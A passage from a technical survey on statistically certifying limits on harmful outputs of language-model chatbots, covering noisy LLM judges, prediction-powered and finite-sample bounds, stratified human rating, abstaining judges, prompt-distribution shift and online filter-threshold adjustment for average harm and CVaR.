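A limit on the exceedance rate requires only a yes-or-no label for each output. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use the human labels to measure how often a language-model judge makes mistakes, then adjust the pass mark for the share of outputs the judge flags. The judge's true positive rate t is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its false positive rate f is the share of harmless outputs it flags. If a share h of outputs is harmful, the judge is expected to flag a share t × h + f × (1 − h) of all outputs.

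Suppose the operator tolerates at most 5% harmful outputs and has 10,000 judge labels and 100 human labels, of which 5 are harmful and 95 harmless. Suppose also that the judge flags an estimated 90% of harmful outputs (t = 0.9) and 5% of harmless ones (f = 0.05). The value 0.9 is a simplification, since with five harmful outputs the nearest possible estimates of t are 0.8 and 1. If a model were exactly at the limit, the judge would flag 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.25% of its outputs.

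The pass mark has to be lower than this, because all the numbers are estimates. With m for the 9.25%, h for the 5% limit, N for the number of judge labels, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of harmful and harmless human-labelled outputs, it is

m − z × √( m(1 − m)/N + h² × t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − h)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ )

where z is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. The square root is 0.0225, so the pass mark is 0.0925 − 0.037, or about 5.6%. Even if a model produced no harmful outputs, the judge would flag 5% of them by mistake. The expected flagged rate is therefore below the pass mark only if the true harm rate is under roughly 0.7%, about a seventh of the limit.

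About 89% of the variance under the square root comes from uncertainty about f and less than 2% from the judge labels, so labelling a million outputs with the judge would still leave the pass mark at about 5.6%.

A direct test on the 100 human labels does better than the noisy-judge test. Under the exact binomial test, a model passes if at most one of the 100 outputs is harmful. A model with a true harm rate of 0.7% passes 84% of the time, and one with a rate of 1.7% passes about half the time. To pass the noisy-judge test half the time, a model needs a rate of about 0.65%.

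If 0.7% of a model's outputs are harmful, about half of all samples of 100 outputs will contain no harmful ones, and the operator cannot estimate t from those samples. The operator could use harmful outputs from another model instead, but the judge may be better or worse at recognising those.

Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their test is more likely than the direct test to certify a safe model. For a judge that flags 90% of harmful outputs (t = 0.9) and a harm limit of 5%, the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags (f) must be below about 3.4% when the true harm rate is just under the limit, and below about 0.5% when the true rate is 2%. Safer models require a lower f because wrongly flagged outputs soon outnumber the harmful ones.

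They also compare their test with prediction-powered tests, which apply the same kind of correction as QuEst to a simple rate. The prediction-powered tests were usually more likely to certify safe models. One reason is that the noisy-judge test uses human labels only to measure the judge's errors and ignores how many of the labelled outputs are harmful. In the worked case, the correlation between human and judge labels is 0.64 for a model at the limit, so the prediction-powered correction reduces the variance of the estimated harm rate by about 40% compared with human labels alone. Here too, the benefit is smaller when harm is rarer. With the same judge and a true rate of 1%, the correlation drops to 0.36 and the reduction to 13%.

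The noisy-judge test has the advantage of showing what is wrong with a judge. An operator who learns that false positives account for most of the margin can rewrite the judge's instructions to reduce them, then test the new version on fresh labels.

### Five harmful examples are too few

Feng and colleagues say the protection against false certification holds for finite samples, but their theorem adds an error term that shrinks only as the numbers of judge labels, harmful examples and harmless examples all grow. This term could be large with five harmful examples.

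For example, suppose a judge catches 60% of harmful outputs and never flags a harmless one, and the model is exactly at the 5% limit. Each of the 100 human-labelled outputs then has a 2% chance of being harmful and missed by the judge. About 13% of the time, the sample includes at least one harmful output but none that the judge missed. The estimates are then t = 1 and f = 0, and the formula does not allow for error in either. The pass mark becomes 4.6%, while the judge flags close to 3% of the 10,000 outputs, so the model passes. The test therefore wrongly certifies the model at least about 13% of the time, although the stated δ is 5%.

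When a judge catches five harmful outputs out of five, the exact 95% lower bound on its true positive rate is only 55%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be poor for very small samples or rare failures, and suggest using exact binomial bounds then. They also show that assuming a range for the judge's error rates, such as a true positive rate above 0.8, makes the test more powerful. But if the assumption is wrong, the test may certify unsafe models too often.

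### Results on three datasets

Feng and colleagues experimented on two collections of online comments and one of chatbot responses, running 1,000 trials for each setting. The comments came from a Jigsaw competition and a set of tweets called Hate Speech Offensive. Small language models classified each comment, and a wrong classification counted as a "failure", so these two experiments tested the statistics on classification errors rather than harmful outputs. The third experiment used SafeRLHF responses from Alpaca 7B, an early open chatbot.

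On all three datasets, the tests kept the false certification rate at about the intended 5%. The noisy-judge test performed clearly better than the direct test when the judge was reliable, but usually worse than the prediction-powered tests. All of them performed well below an ideal test given the judge's exact error rates. For the Jigsaw comments, requiring two differently instructed judges to agree before counting a failure gave a better combination of error rates than either judge alone.

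The estimates can be unstable. An appendix lists four samples of 25 tweets for the same classifier and judge, with estimated false positive rates of 0, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.53. The researchers picked these samples because the tests disagreed on them, so the spread is wider than usual. The 0.53 was an overestimate, and it raised the pass mark so far that the test approved the classifier even though its error rate was 41% and the limit was 30%.

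That 41% is also far above the rates that matter for severe harm, so these experiments provide little evidence of how the test would perform with a limit of 1% or 0.1%.

### Bounds that hold for small samples

In 2024, Einbinder and colleagues brought prediction-powered inference into risk control. This method combines a few true labels with many predicted ones. They gave two bounds that need no normal approximation.

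For yes-or-no losses, the operator uses the inequality from the section on choosing a harm score. The operator computes exact binomial bounds on two shares of outputs, those the scorer flags and those that people would call harmful but the scorer does not flag, and adds the bounds. The 50,000 scores give a very precise estimate of the flagged share, so its bound needs only a small part of δ, such as 0.005 out of 0.05.

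In the opening example, the scorer flags 1,000 of the 50,000 unrated outputs and misses 10 of the 20 harmful ones among the 500 rated. The two bounds are about 2.2% and 3.4%, which add up to 5.6%, hardly better than the 5.8% from the ratings alone. If the scorer had caught 18 of the 20 and flagged 3.6% of the unrated outputs, the total would be 5.1%. Every harmless output that the scorer flags adds to the bound, so this method suits scorers with few false alarms.

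The other bound works for any loss between 0 and 1. The operator assigns 100 unrated outputs to each of the 500 rated ones. For each group, the operator takes the average automated loss of the 100 unrated outputs, adds the human loss of the rated output, and subtracts its automated loss. If the scorer flags 2 of the 100 and misses a rated output that people call harmful, the result is 0.02 + 1 − 0 = 1.02. The 500 results are independent, lie between −1 and 2, and have the true risk as their expected value, so an upper confidence bound on their mean is valid at any sample size.

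Einbinder and colleagues study average losses, not tails. But the operator can still get a finite-sample upper bound on the CVaR of human ratings by using each rating's excess over a fixed cut-off as the loss, as in the section on collecting data.

This method fixes the scorer's weight at 1, because tuning the weight on the same ratings would break the finite-sample guarantee. If human and automated losses have equal variance, a correlation below about 0.5 between them makes the estimate less precise than using the human ratings alone. The operator should estimate the correlation on earlier data and leave the scorer out if it is too low.

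In the ImageNet test, a normal-approximation version exceeded the error limit 18% of the time with 130 true labels, more than the 10% that δ allowed. Both finite-sample bounds were valid. The yes-or-no version was tighter than the general one with few labels but looser with a few thousand.

### Which outputs people should rate

All of these methods assume that the operator chose the rated outputs at random. If people rate only the outputs with the highest automated scores, where most of the harm seems to be, the operator can find the scorer's false alarms but not the harms it missed.

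The operator can still rate suspicious outputs more often, as long as every output has a known chance of selection and the calculation corrects for it. The simplest way is to divide the outputs into bands by automated score, sample at random within each band, and weight each band's harm rate by its share of all outputs. The estimate is most precise when the number of ratings in each band is proportional to the band's share times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its harm rate. Suppose there are three bands:

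| Automated score | Share of outputs | Harm rate | Ratings, random choice | Ratings, best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 0.2% | 450 | 278 |
| Middle | 8% | 10% | 40 | 166 |
| High | 2% | 80% | 10 | 56 |

The overall harm rate is 2.58%. With 500 random ratings and without the scores, the standard error is 0.71 percentage points. Choosing the ratings at random and then weighting the score bands lowers it to 0.49, and dividing the ratings among the bands in the best way lowers it to 0.32. With that division, 500 ratings give the same precision as about 2,400 random ones.

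The standard error overstates how well this works for a certificate. If none of the 278 outputs in the low band is harmful, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the band's harm rate is below 1.1%. This adds almost a full percentage point to the overall bound, more than five times the band's actual contribution. An operator who needs an upper bound should therefore rate more low-scoring outputs than the formula suggests.

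The operator has to fix the allocation before seeing the ratings, using guesses or earlier data to estimate the harm rates. Einbinder and colleagues mention a concurrent method for choosing which inputs to label as they arrive. Its guarantee stays valid at every step if the risk changes in only one direction as the threshold rises.

### Judges that abstain

An automated judge's uncertainty could also determine which cases to leave to people. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lets a language-model judge abstain when it is uncertain which of two responses is better. The method runs the judge on both orders of the responses, averages the probabilities it gives for the same response, and treats an average near 50% as uncertain. Averaging reduces the effect of a judge's preference for whichever response comes first.

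A calibration set with human preferences determines how much uncertainty to accept. For a target error rate of 10%, each correct judgment that the system accepts adds 0.1 to a balance and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The method picks the highest uncertainty threshold at which the balance is at least 1. Ten correct judgments would be enough if there were no errors, and five errors would require 55.

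With this target, the error rate among accepted judgments averaged 9.7% to 9.9% across four judges and three benchmarks. Without abstention, it was 22% to 27% on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. Reaching the target on MT-Bench required accepting only 25% of judgments from the smallest judge, Qwen2.5 7B, and 54% from Llama 3.1 70B. On RewardBench, an easier benchmark, acceptance rates for the four judges were 59% to 98%. Like MultiRisk's guarantee, this one holds on average over calibration sets and has no δ.

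Safety checks usually need a verdict on a single response. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad give a method for this in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), though they apply it to the correctness of factual answers. When the judge's confidence is low, it searches the web and tries again, and it abstains if its confidence is still low. The method puts an exact binomial bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts.

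That bound is valid for a single pair of uncertainty thresholds, one for each attempt, fixed in advance. Searching for the pair that accepts the most verdicts creates the same problem as choosing among many prompts, and the researchers report a variant with a Bonferroni correction. With 500 calibration examples, there may be 250,000 pairs to try. At a target of 10%, the correction then requires a pair to have at least 147 accepted verdicts without an error, compared with 29 for a single fixed pair.

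To keep harm below a limit, the operator also has to account for outputs that get no verdict from the judge. Suppose a safety judge gives a verdict on 90% of outputs, and at most 1% of those verdicts are wrong. Harms missed in those verdicts add at most 0.9 percentage points to the flagged rate. But if 20% of the undecided outputs are harmful, they add another 2 points. The undecided outputs are therefore a natural choice for extra human ratings.

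### When the raters disagree

The methods above treat a human rating as the truth, although people often disagree about harm. Feng and colleagues assume that each output has one correct label and call safety judgments an unsolved case for their test. They suggest that future versions treat human ratings as imperfect evidence of the true label.

Rating errors matter most when harm is rare. If 0.5% of outputs are harmful and raters wrongly label 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, two thirds of the "harmful" labels are mistakes. Measured against those labels, a judge that catches 90% of the truly harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones would appear to catch only about a third of harmful outputs.

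When raters genuinely disagree, the operator has to decide whose rating the limit applies to. Suppose that for every output, one person in ten would give a harm rating of 1 and the rest would give 0. If one randomly chosen person rates each output, 10% of the ratings are 1 and the CVaR at β = 0.90 is 1. If the harm score is instead the average over all possible raters, every output scores 0.10 and the CVaR is 0.10.

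A small panel only partly closes this gap. With five raters per output, some panels happen to include two or three people who object, and the CVaR of the panel averages is 0.38. The number of raters per output doesn't change the mean harm score on average, so an operator with a fixed budget learns more about it from one rating each on many outputs. Limiting the tail of the average opinion requires several ratings per output, which leaves fewer outputs for the calibration set.

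The operator should include the rule for combining ratings in the definition of the harm score, for example "the average of five raters from this pool". The bound then applies to that score, including its noise. Recruiting different raters or switching from five to three changes the harm score and requires a new calibration.

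## Correcting the bound when deployment prompts differ from calibration prompts

A chatbot's harm rate depends on what people ask, so it can rise several-fold even if the chatbot doesn't change. Suppose 0.2% of outputs score above α on ordinary prompts, and 8% do on hostile prompts, which are written to provoke harmful answers. If 1% of prompts are hostile, the overall exceedance rate is 0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 8%, or 0.28%. If the hostile share rises to 10%, the rate becomes 0.98%.

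An operator who calibrated on the original mix could have correctly certified a VaR limit at β = 0.995, which allows at most 0.5% of outputs to exceed α. The chatbot would break that limit once the share of hostile prompts passed about 3.8%. A larger calibration set from the original mix wouldn't prevent this, because it would only measure that mix more precisely.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, measured how much the tail of the toxicity distribution can shift with the prompts. They had GPT-2 continue 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and sorted the prompts into four bands by prompt toxicity. The 0.9 quantile of the continuations' toxicity was 0.004 in the least toxic band and 0.583 in the most toxic. They then presented the bands one after another, using a threshold calibrated once at the start. Outputs should have exceeded this threshold 10% of the time, but they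 did so 13.3% of the time overall and 14.4% just after a change of band.

Some shifts in prompts barely change the tail of the risk distribution. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the same researchers measured risk as the probability that a model gave to wrong answers. The median risk ranged from 0.097 to 0.551 across subject areas, but the 0.9 quantile stayed between 0.955 and 0.980, and the fixed threshold still worked.

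### A separate bound for each kind of prompt

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each category of prompt separately. Suppose the operator has 5,000 ordinary prompts with 10 exceedances and 1,000 hostile prompts with 80. If the operator splits δ = 0.05 equally between the two categories, the exact binomial upper bounds are 0.37% for ordinary prompts and 9.9% for hostile ones. If a share h of deployment prompts is hostile, the overall exceedance rate is at most (1 − h) × 0.37% + h × 9.9%, with 95% confidence.

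| Hostile share | True exceedance rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.28% | 0.46% |
| 10% | 0.98% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 8% | 9.9% |

The bound holds for every mix of prompts at once, so the operator can claim that the VaR limit at 0.995 holds as long as at most 1.4% of prompts are hostile. To check this condition during deployment, the operator needs a reliable way to recognise hostile prompts but no harm scores. An operator who knows nothing about the mix has to assume the worst case, in which every prompt is hostile. The bound is then 9.9%, which is useless for a service with mostly ordinary users. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives this kind of worst-case guarantee for prediction sets, which are sets of possible answers built to contain the right one with a stated probability.

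The largest VaR among the categories is a valid bound on VaR for any mix of them, but the same isn't true of CVaR. Suppose outputs in category A always score 0.5, while outputs in category B score 1 in 2.5% of cases and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.95, each category has a CVaR of 0.5. In an equal mix, 1.25% of all outputs score 1, and the other 3.75% in the worst 5% score 0.5, so the CVaR is 0.625. The worst mix, with 2.6% of prompts from category A, has a CVaR of 0.74.

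Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives a valid bound when the same cut-off c is used for every category. The average excess over c in any mix is at most the largest category average, so using that largest average in the formula bounds the CVaR of every mix. In the example, the lowest such bound is 0.74, at a c of about 0.49. *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2020) describes this worst-case CVaR, which Zhu and Fukushima defined for investments whose returns may follow any mixture of several distributions. With calibration data, the operator fixes c in advance and uses an upper confidence bound on the average excess in each category.

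Category bounds still assume that the mix of prompts within each category stays the same. If attackers replace blunt requests with tested jailbreaks, the exceedance rate on hostile prompts could rise from 8% to 40% while the share of hostile prompts stays at 1%. Finer categories make such a shift easier to detect, but each category then has fewer calibration prompts and a smaller share of δ.

### Prompt Risk Control's method for a changed mix

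The covariate-shift method of Zollo and colleagues needs no categories chosen in advance. The operator needs scored calibration prompts and a sample of unscored prompts from deployment. In their example, a hospital wants a model to summarise doctors' notes. It has scored summaries from another hospital, but only unscored recent notes of its own, with a different seasonal mix of diagnoses. The method assumes covariate shift, so the harm distribution for any given prompt has to stay the same. The operator:

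1. estimates a weight for each calibration prompt, which is how many times likelier that prompt is in deployment than in calibration;
2. keeps each calibration example with a probability equal to its weight divided by b, a number at least as large as the largest weight;
3. builds an upper band on the quantiles of the kept scores, as in the earlier section on computing bounds;
4. widens the band to allow for error in the weights;
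5. computes the VaR, CVaR or another risk from the widened band.

In the first step, a classifier learns to tell calibration prompts from deployment prompts. A prompt that looks much more like a deployment prompt than a calibration prompt gets a high weight. The method turns the classifier's outputs into an interval for each weight and uses the midpoint as the estimate. If the two prompt distributions are smooth enough, all the intervals contain the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ_w. The final bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w.

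The second step is called *rejection sampling*. Suppose 1% of the 6,000 calibration prompts are hostile, compared with 10% in deployment. Hostile prompts then have a weight of 10, and ordinary ones 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. With b = 10, the operator keeps all 60 hostile examples and about 540 of the 5,940 ordinary ones, which gives about 600 examples with the same mix as deployment.

The average weight over the calibration distribution is always 1, so the expected size of the kept sample is n/b. In the table, b is the largest weight. The last column gives the CVaR bound at β = 0.90, before the fourth step, computed from the DKW band if every kept score is zero.

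| Hostile share in deployment | Largest weight | Examples kept from 6,000 | CVaR bound, all scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 1 | 6,000 | 0.175 |
| 2% | 2 | 3,000 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 10 | 600 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 50 | 120 | 1 |

For a VaR limit at β = 0.999, the kept sample must contain at least 2,995 examples, so the operator needs about 30,000 calibration prompts when b is 10.

The operator could instead score 600 prompts from deployment, which would give the same precision as reweighting 6,000 old ones, with no error from the weights. This is usually easy with an automated scorer, because the operator already has the new prompts and only has to run the model on them. Reweighting makes more sense when people supply the harm scores or, as Zollo and colleagues mention, when the queries are too objectionable to have scored.

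### What the correction does to the tail

The fourth step is where the method runs into trouble with rare harms. Let ε be the width of the widest weight interval. The band from the third step gives a lower bound on F(x), the share of outputs scoring at most x, and the correction subtracts

s = ε/(1 − ε)

from that lower bound at every x. It requires ε to be below 1. (The formula printed in the paper then takes the smaller of the result and zero. This must be a misprint for the larger, since a lower bound that is never above zero would be useless.)

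After the subtraction, the old bound on Q(p + s) becomes the bound on Q(p). As in the DKW band, this bound is 1, the maximum score, wherever p + s is above 1. The VaR bound is therefore 1 whenever s is larger than 1 − β. The CVaR bound is at least s/(1 − β), even if every observed score is zero.

| β | VaR bound is always 1 if ε is above | CVaR bound can't be as low as 0.05 if ε is above |
|---|---|---|
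| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.024 |
| 0.90 | 0.091 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0005 |

These figures leave out sampling error, so the real requirements are stricter.

For a CVaR limit of 0.05 at β = 0.90, the operator has to know every weight to within ±0.0025. For the hostile prompts, which have a weight of 10, that is a relative error of 0.025%. The weight depends on the share of calibration prompts that are hostile, and estimating this share so precisely would take a sample with around 60 million hostile prompts. A more realistic interval for the weight might run from 8 to 12, in which case ε is 4 and the method gives no bound.

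A CVaR bound can remain useful after this correction only if the mix of prompts has hardly changed or the operator knows the weights almost exactly. This limitation comes largely from the form of the correction, which subtracts the worst error in any weight from the whole distribution.

For a limit on the exceedance rate, another calculation is less sensitive to overestimated weights. The rate in deployment is the average, over calibration examples, of the weight if the score is above α and zero otherwise. Replacing each weight with the upper end of its interval can only raise this average. If the upper ends are 20% too high, the average is at most 20% too high.

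In the example, the upper ends of the weights might be 12 for hostile prompts and 0.93 for ordinary ones. The operator keeps each example with probability equal to its upper weight divided by 12, then counts the kept examples that score above α. About 6 of the original 6,000 will meet both conditions. The exact 95% upper bound on the chance of meeting both is then 0.20%, and multiplying by 12 bounds the exceedance rate at 2.4%. This bound is loose, since the true rate is 0.98%, but it is much better than no bound. The same calculation works for CVaR if the operator uses the excess over a fixed cut-off instead of counting exceedances.

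### The red-team experiment

Zollo and colleagues tested their method on a large shift, from ordinary to hostile queries. They calibrated on 40,000 scored examples from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and used 38,961 queries from Anthropic's red-team set as the unscored deployment sample. They fixed the system prompt in advance. They trained the classifier on 8,000 data points, grouped the weights into five bins, and set δ and δ_w to 0.05 each, so the final bound should hold with 90% confidence.

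| Median toxicity of outputs to hostile queries | Value |
|---|---|
| Bound without a correction | 0.00078 |
| Corrected bound | 0.01541 |
| Measured on test data | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was too low, but only by 0.00005, which hardly matters on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrected bound held and was nearly 19 times the measured value. An operator with a limit of 0.05 would have made the same decision with either bound.

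The experiment also bounds only the median, so it gives no evidence about the tail. The correction loosens the bound least at the median. In the last table, a weight error that leaves a usable median bound can make the VaR bound at 0.99 equal to 1. The paper reports neither ε nor the size of the kept sample for this experiment, so a reader can't work out what bound the same data would have given at 0.925, the level used in the chatbot experiment.

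The two datasets probably overlap more than ordinary and hostile traffic would on a real service. The "ordinary" data included the request for help with a mass killing from the chatbot experiment. Without such examples in the calibration data, the weights on hostile queries would have been much larger.

### Later work on reweighting

Statisticians developed weighted bounds for whole distributions to predict how a new decision rule would perform from data collected under an old one. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) builds a confidence band from weighted observations and derives bounds on quantiles and CVaR from it. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (2021) gives finite-sample bounds on weighted distributions and on the risks computed from them. Both weight every observation instead of discarding most of them. In *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*,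 Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) construct weighted bands that stay valid throughout as data arrive, even if the weights have no upper limit. However, the operator has to know the weights, and nobody knows them for a chatbot's prompts.

Learned weights can make a guarantee fail badly. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, attribute this to overfitting in the weights and high variance in the threshold, and propose capping the weights. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that capping generally biases the estimated risk. For a harm limit, the estimate is likely to be too low, because the prompts with the largest weights are often the hostile ones. In the running example, capping the weight of hostile prompts at 5 instead of 10 would lower the estimated exceedance rate from 0.98% to 0.58%.

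Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, tested how much harder certification becomes when the weights are unknown. They simulated 1,024 cases of a question-answering system that had to keep its error rate below a limit while answering at least a given share of questions. Their procedure certified 583 cases with the true weights and 8 with estimated weights, with no violations either way. A method that used only an upper limit on the weights certified none, and they prove that such a limit isn't enough information in general. A simpler method with no guarantee produced clear violations in 662 cases. When they calibrated on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and then moved to questions about news stories, their procedure certified nothing.

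That result concerns error rates, and so does most other recent work. *High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) extends the *Learn then Test* framework to cases where the mix of inputs changes after calibration. *Conformal Inference Under High-Dimensional Covariate Shifts via Likelihood-Ratio Regularization* (Joshi et al., 2025) corrects prediction sets for a language model that answers exam questions. *Conformal Risk Training* controls CVaR instead, but only if calibration and deployment losses are interchangeable, so its guarantee doesn't cover a changed mix. Nobody appears to have tested a reweighted CVaR bound on a language model's harmful outputs.

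### Changes that reweighting can't repair

If a kind of prompt never appears in calibration, reweighting can't correct for its absence. Suppose users start uploading photographs to a chatbot that the operator calibrated on text. The operator has no harm scores for such prompts, and rejection sampling can't create any. The operator can, however, estimate the share u of deployment prompts that are unlike anything in the calibration set and assume that each one produces the maximum harm score. This adds at most u to the exceedance rate and, as with the retry gap, at most u/(1 − β) to the CVaR.

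Standards of harm can change too. After a new law or a public scandal, people may give a high harm rating to an answer they used to accept. The prompts and outputs are the same as before, so every weight is 1 and the method does not correct the bound. The operator needs new ratings, but can collect them on the old outputs.

Updating the model or scorer changes the harm score a given prompt leads to, which breaks the covariate-shift assumption. Even small changes to the settings do this. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) calibrated prediction sets under one combination of temperature and quantization (rounding a model's parameters to save memory) and used them under another. The sets should have contained the right answer 90% of the time. They did when the settings matched, but under the worst mismatch they fell short for almost every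 model.

A new prompt template can push the risk above its limit. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a model answered only when it was confident enough, with a limit of 0.10 on the risk of error. The risk stayed within the limit, at 0.078, when the prompts switched to formal wording, but rose to 0.203 when they asked the model to reason step by step. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled examples with the new template brought it down to 0.067. Needing so few examples makes recalibration the obvious response to any planned change, although a limit on rare harms would take many more. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) likewise treats the model, decoding settings, system prompt and prompt distribution as parts of one certificate, and requires a new labelled sample when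 any of them changes.

Users who adapt are harder to deal with, because the mix of prompts then depends on the configuration the operator chooses. A looser filter attracts people who want what it lets through. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, propose starting with a threshold that is certainly safe and loosening it in steps. At each step, the operator collects new data under the current threshold and moves to a looser one only if

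measured loss + sampling margin + τ × (change in threshold) ≤ α

The last term accounts for how people react to the change. If the limit is 0.10, the measured loss at the new threshold is 0.03, the margin is 0.01 and τ is 0.5, the operator could loosen the threshold by up to 0.12. With high probability, the loss stays within the limit at every threshold along the way.

The guarantee requires τ to be larger than the true strength of the reaction, which the operator has to guess from knowledge of the field. Li and colleagues tested the method on credit-default predictions, where applicants adjust gradually to a bank's rules, but attackers on a chatbot may adapt abruptly. If one person finds a jailbreak that works at the new threshold and posts it online, the harm rate could jump within hours, even if the threshold changed very little. Zollo and colleagues make a related point about red-team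 data, that prompts an operator could easily anticipate wouldn't be adversarial.

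## Adjusting the filter during deployment

An operator can also correct the filter while the chatbot is running, by rating outputs and moving the threshold λ after each one. Nobody then has to predict how the prompts will change. The simplest rule controls average harm:

new λ = old λ + γ × (α − harm score)

Here γ is a step size, and a lower λ means a stricter filter. Suppose α is 0.05 and γ is 0.1. An output that scores 0.8 lowers λ by 0.075, and one that scores 0 raises it by 0.005, so it takes 15 outputs that score 0 to bring λ back to its value before the harmful output.

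Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a rule of this kind for prediction sets. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, extended it to any decision with a bounded loss. The proof is short. Adding up the updates over T rounds gives

average harm = α + (first λ − last λ)/(γ × T)

The last λ can't be far below zero. When λ is negative, the filter blocks every output, and because refusals score zero for harm, λ rises again. The average harm therefore exceeds α by at most (λ₁/γ + 1)/T, where λ₁ is the first threshold. If λ₁ is 0.5, this is 6/T, or 0.006 after 1,000 rounds. Lekeufack and colleagues need a safe setting like this for their proof. A chatbot always has one because it can refuse, but a robot in a crowd may not.

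The bound holds for every sequence of prompts, even if an attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the current threshold. It has no failure probability δ because it doesn't depend on a random sample. But it limits only the average harm over past rounds, and doesn't give the probability that the next output will be harmful.

### Why the rule fails for CVaR

A limit on average harm doesn't limit the tail. If one output in 20 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.05, but the CVaR at β = 0.85 is 0.33.

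Replacing the harm score in the rule with a CVaR doesn't work either, because a single output has no CVaR. Whether an output that scores 0.3 belongs to the worst 15% depends on the scores in all the other rounds, including later ones.

The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gets around this. For a fixed cut-off c, each round has a *surrogate loss*:

c + (amount by which the harm score exceeds c)/(1 − β)

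The CVaR over T rounds is the smallest average surrogate loss that any single cut-off c can give. Rockafellar and Uryasev also proved that the VaR is one of the cut-offs that give this minimum. The operator could apply the simple rule to the surrogate loss, but the best cut-off is known only after the last round.

### Learning the cut-off

Chen and colleagues solved this in 2026 by updating the cut-off as well as the threshold. In each round, their method:

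1. filters the candidate outputs with the current λ and records the worst human rating among those that pass, or zero if none do;
2. computes the surrogate loss with the current c;
3. moves λ by γ × (α − surrogate loss), which is the *outer update*;
4. chooses a new c, which is the *inner update*.

The new c minimises the total surrogate loss over all rounds so far plus a penalty of √q × (c − 0.5)². The penalty keeps c from changing sharply when there are few scores. At β = 0.85, q starts at 32.1, then grows by 1 after each score at or below c and by 32.1 after each score above c.

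Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.05, and λ and c both start at 0.5. The first output is harmless, and the second scores 0.8.

| Round | λ | c | Harm score | Surrogate loss | New λ | New c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.413 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 0.413 | 0.8 | 2.992 | 0.335 | 0.789 |

In round 1, the score doesn't exceed c, so the surrogate loss is c, or 0.5. The outer update lowers λ by 0.05 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.02. For the inner update, q is now 33.1, and the new c is 0.413, the value that minimises c + 5.75 × (c − 0.5)².

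In round 2, the score exceeds c by 0.387, so the surrogate loss is 0.413 + 0.387/0.15 = 2.992. This lowers λ by 0.145. The inner update now minimises 2c + (0.8 − c)/0.15 + 8.08 × (c − 0.5)², which raises c to 0.789.

The threshold λ fell after the harmless output too, because the surrogate loss is never smaller than c, and λ keeps falling as long as c is above α. If every later output were harmless, c would take another 12 rounds to drop below 0.1, and λ would have fallen to 0.12 by then. Chen and colleagues exclude the first 100 rounds from their results as a burn-in period, but a real chatbot's users would still receive the outputs from those rounds.

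### How much excess the guarantee allows

Chen and colleagues prove that, for any sequence of prompts,

CVaR of the T realised harm scores ≤ α + C/√T

where C is a constant that depends on β, α and the settings. The proof combines two results. The outer update keeps the average surrogate loss close to α, and the inner update keeps that average close to what the best single cut-off would have given, which is the CVaR. The second result has to hold in both directions. Because c changes between rounds, the average surrogate loss could otherwise be well below the CVaR, and keeping it near α would prove nothing.

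The paper doesn't work out the constant for its own experiment, but the theorems contain everything needed except the starting threshold. With β = 0.85, α = 0.1, γ = 0.05, T = 10,000 and a starting threshold of 0.5, the permitted excess has three parts:

- 0.137 because the outer update has to work with a changing cut-off;
- 0.011 for the starting threshold and the largest single step;
- 0.043 for the difference between the learned cut-offs and the best fixed one.

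These add up to an excess of 0.19, almost twice the target, so the theorem allows a CVaR as high as 0.29 after 10,000 rated rounds. Combining the steps of the proof more carefully lowers the excess to about 0.105, still larger than the target. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 3.2 million rounds under the theorems as stated.

An operator can get a much stronger guarantee by dropping the inner update and fixing c in advance, at α or below. The surrogate loss is then an ordinary per-round loss, so the argument for average harm applies directly and shows that the CVaR exceeds α by at most (λ₁/γ + 1/(1 − β) − α)/T.

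| β | Permitted excess, learned cut-off | Permitted excess, cut-off fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.0014 |
| 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.0017 |
| 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.0020 |
| 0.95 | 1.3 | 0.0030 |

The table uses the same settings as before. At β = 0.95, the theorem for the learned cut-off is trivially true because no harm score can be above 1.

A badly chosen fixed cut-off c makes the filter too strict. With c = 0, β = 0.85 and a CVaR limit of α = 0.1, the rule limits average harm to 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. If every output scored 0.05, the CVaR would be 0.05, well within the limit, but the rule would keep tightening the filter. If at least 85% of rounds score zero, a cut-off of 0 doesn't make the filter stricter than necessary, because the CVaR is then exactly the average divided by 0.15. Otherwise, the operator can set c near the VaR of earlier data, as long as c is no higher than α.

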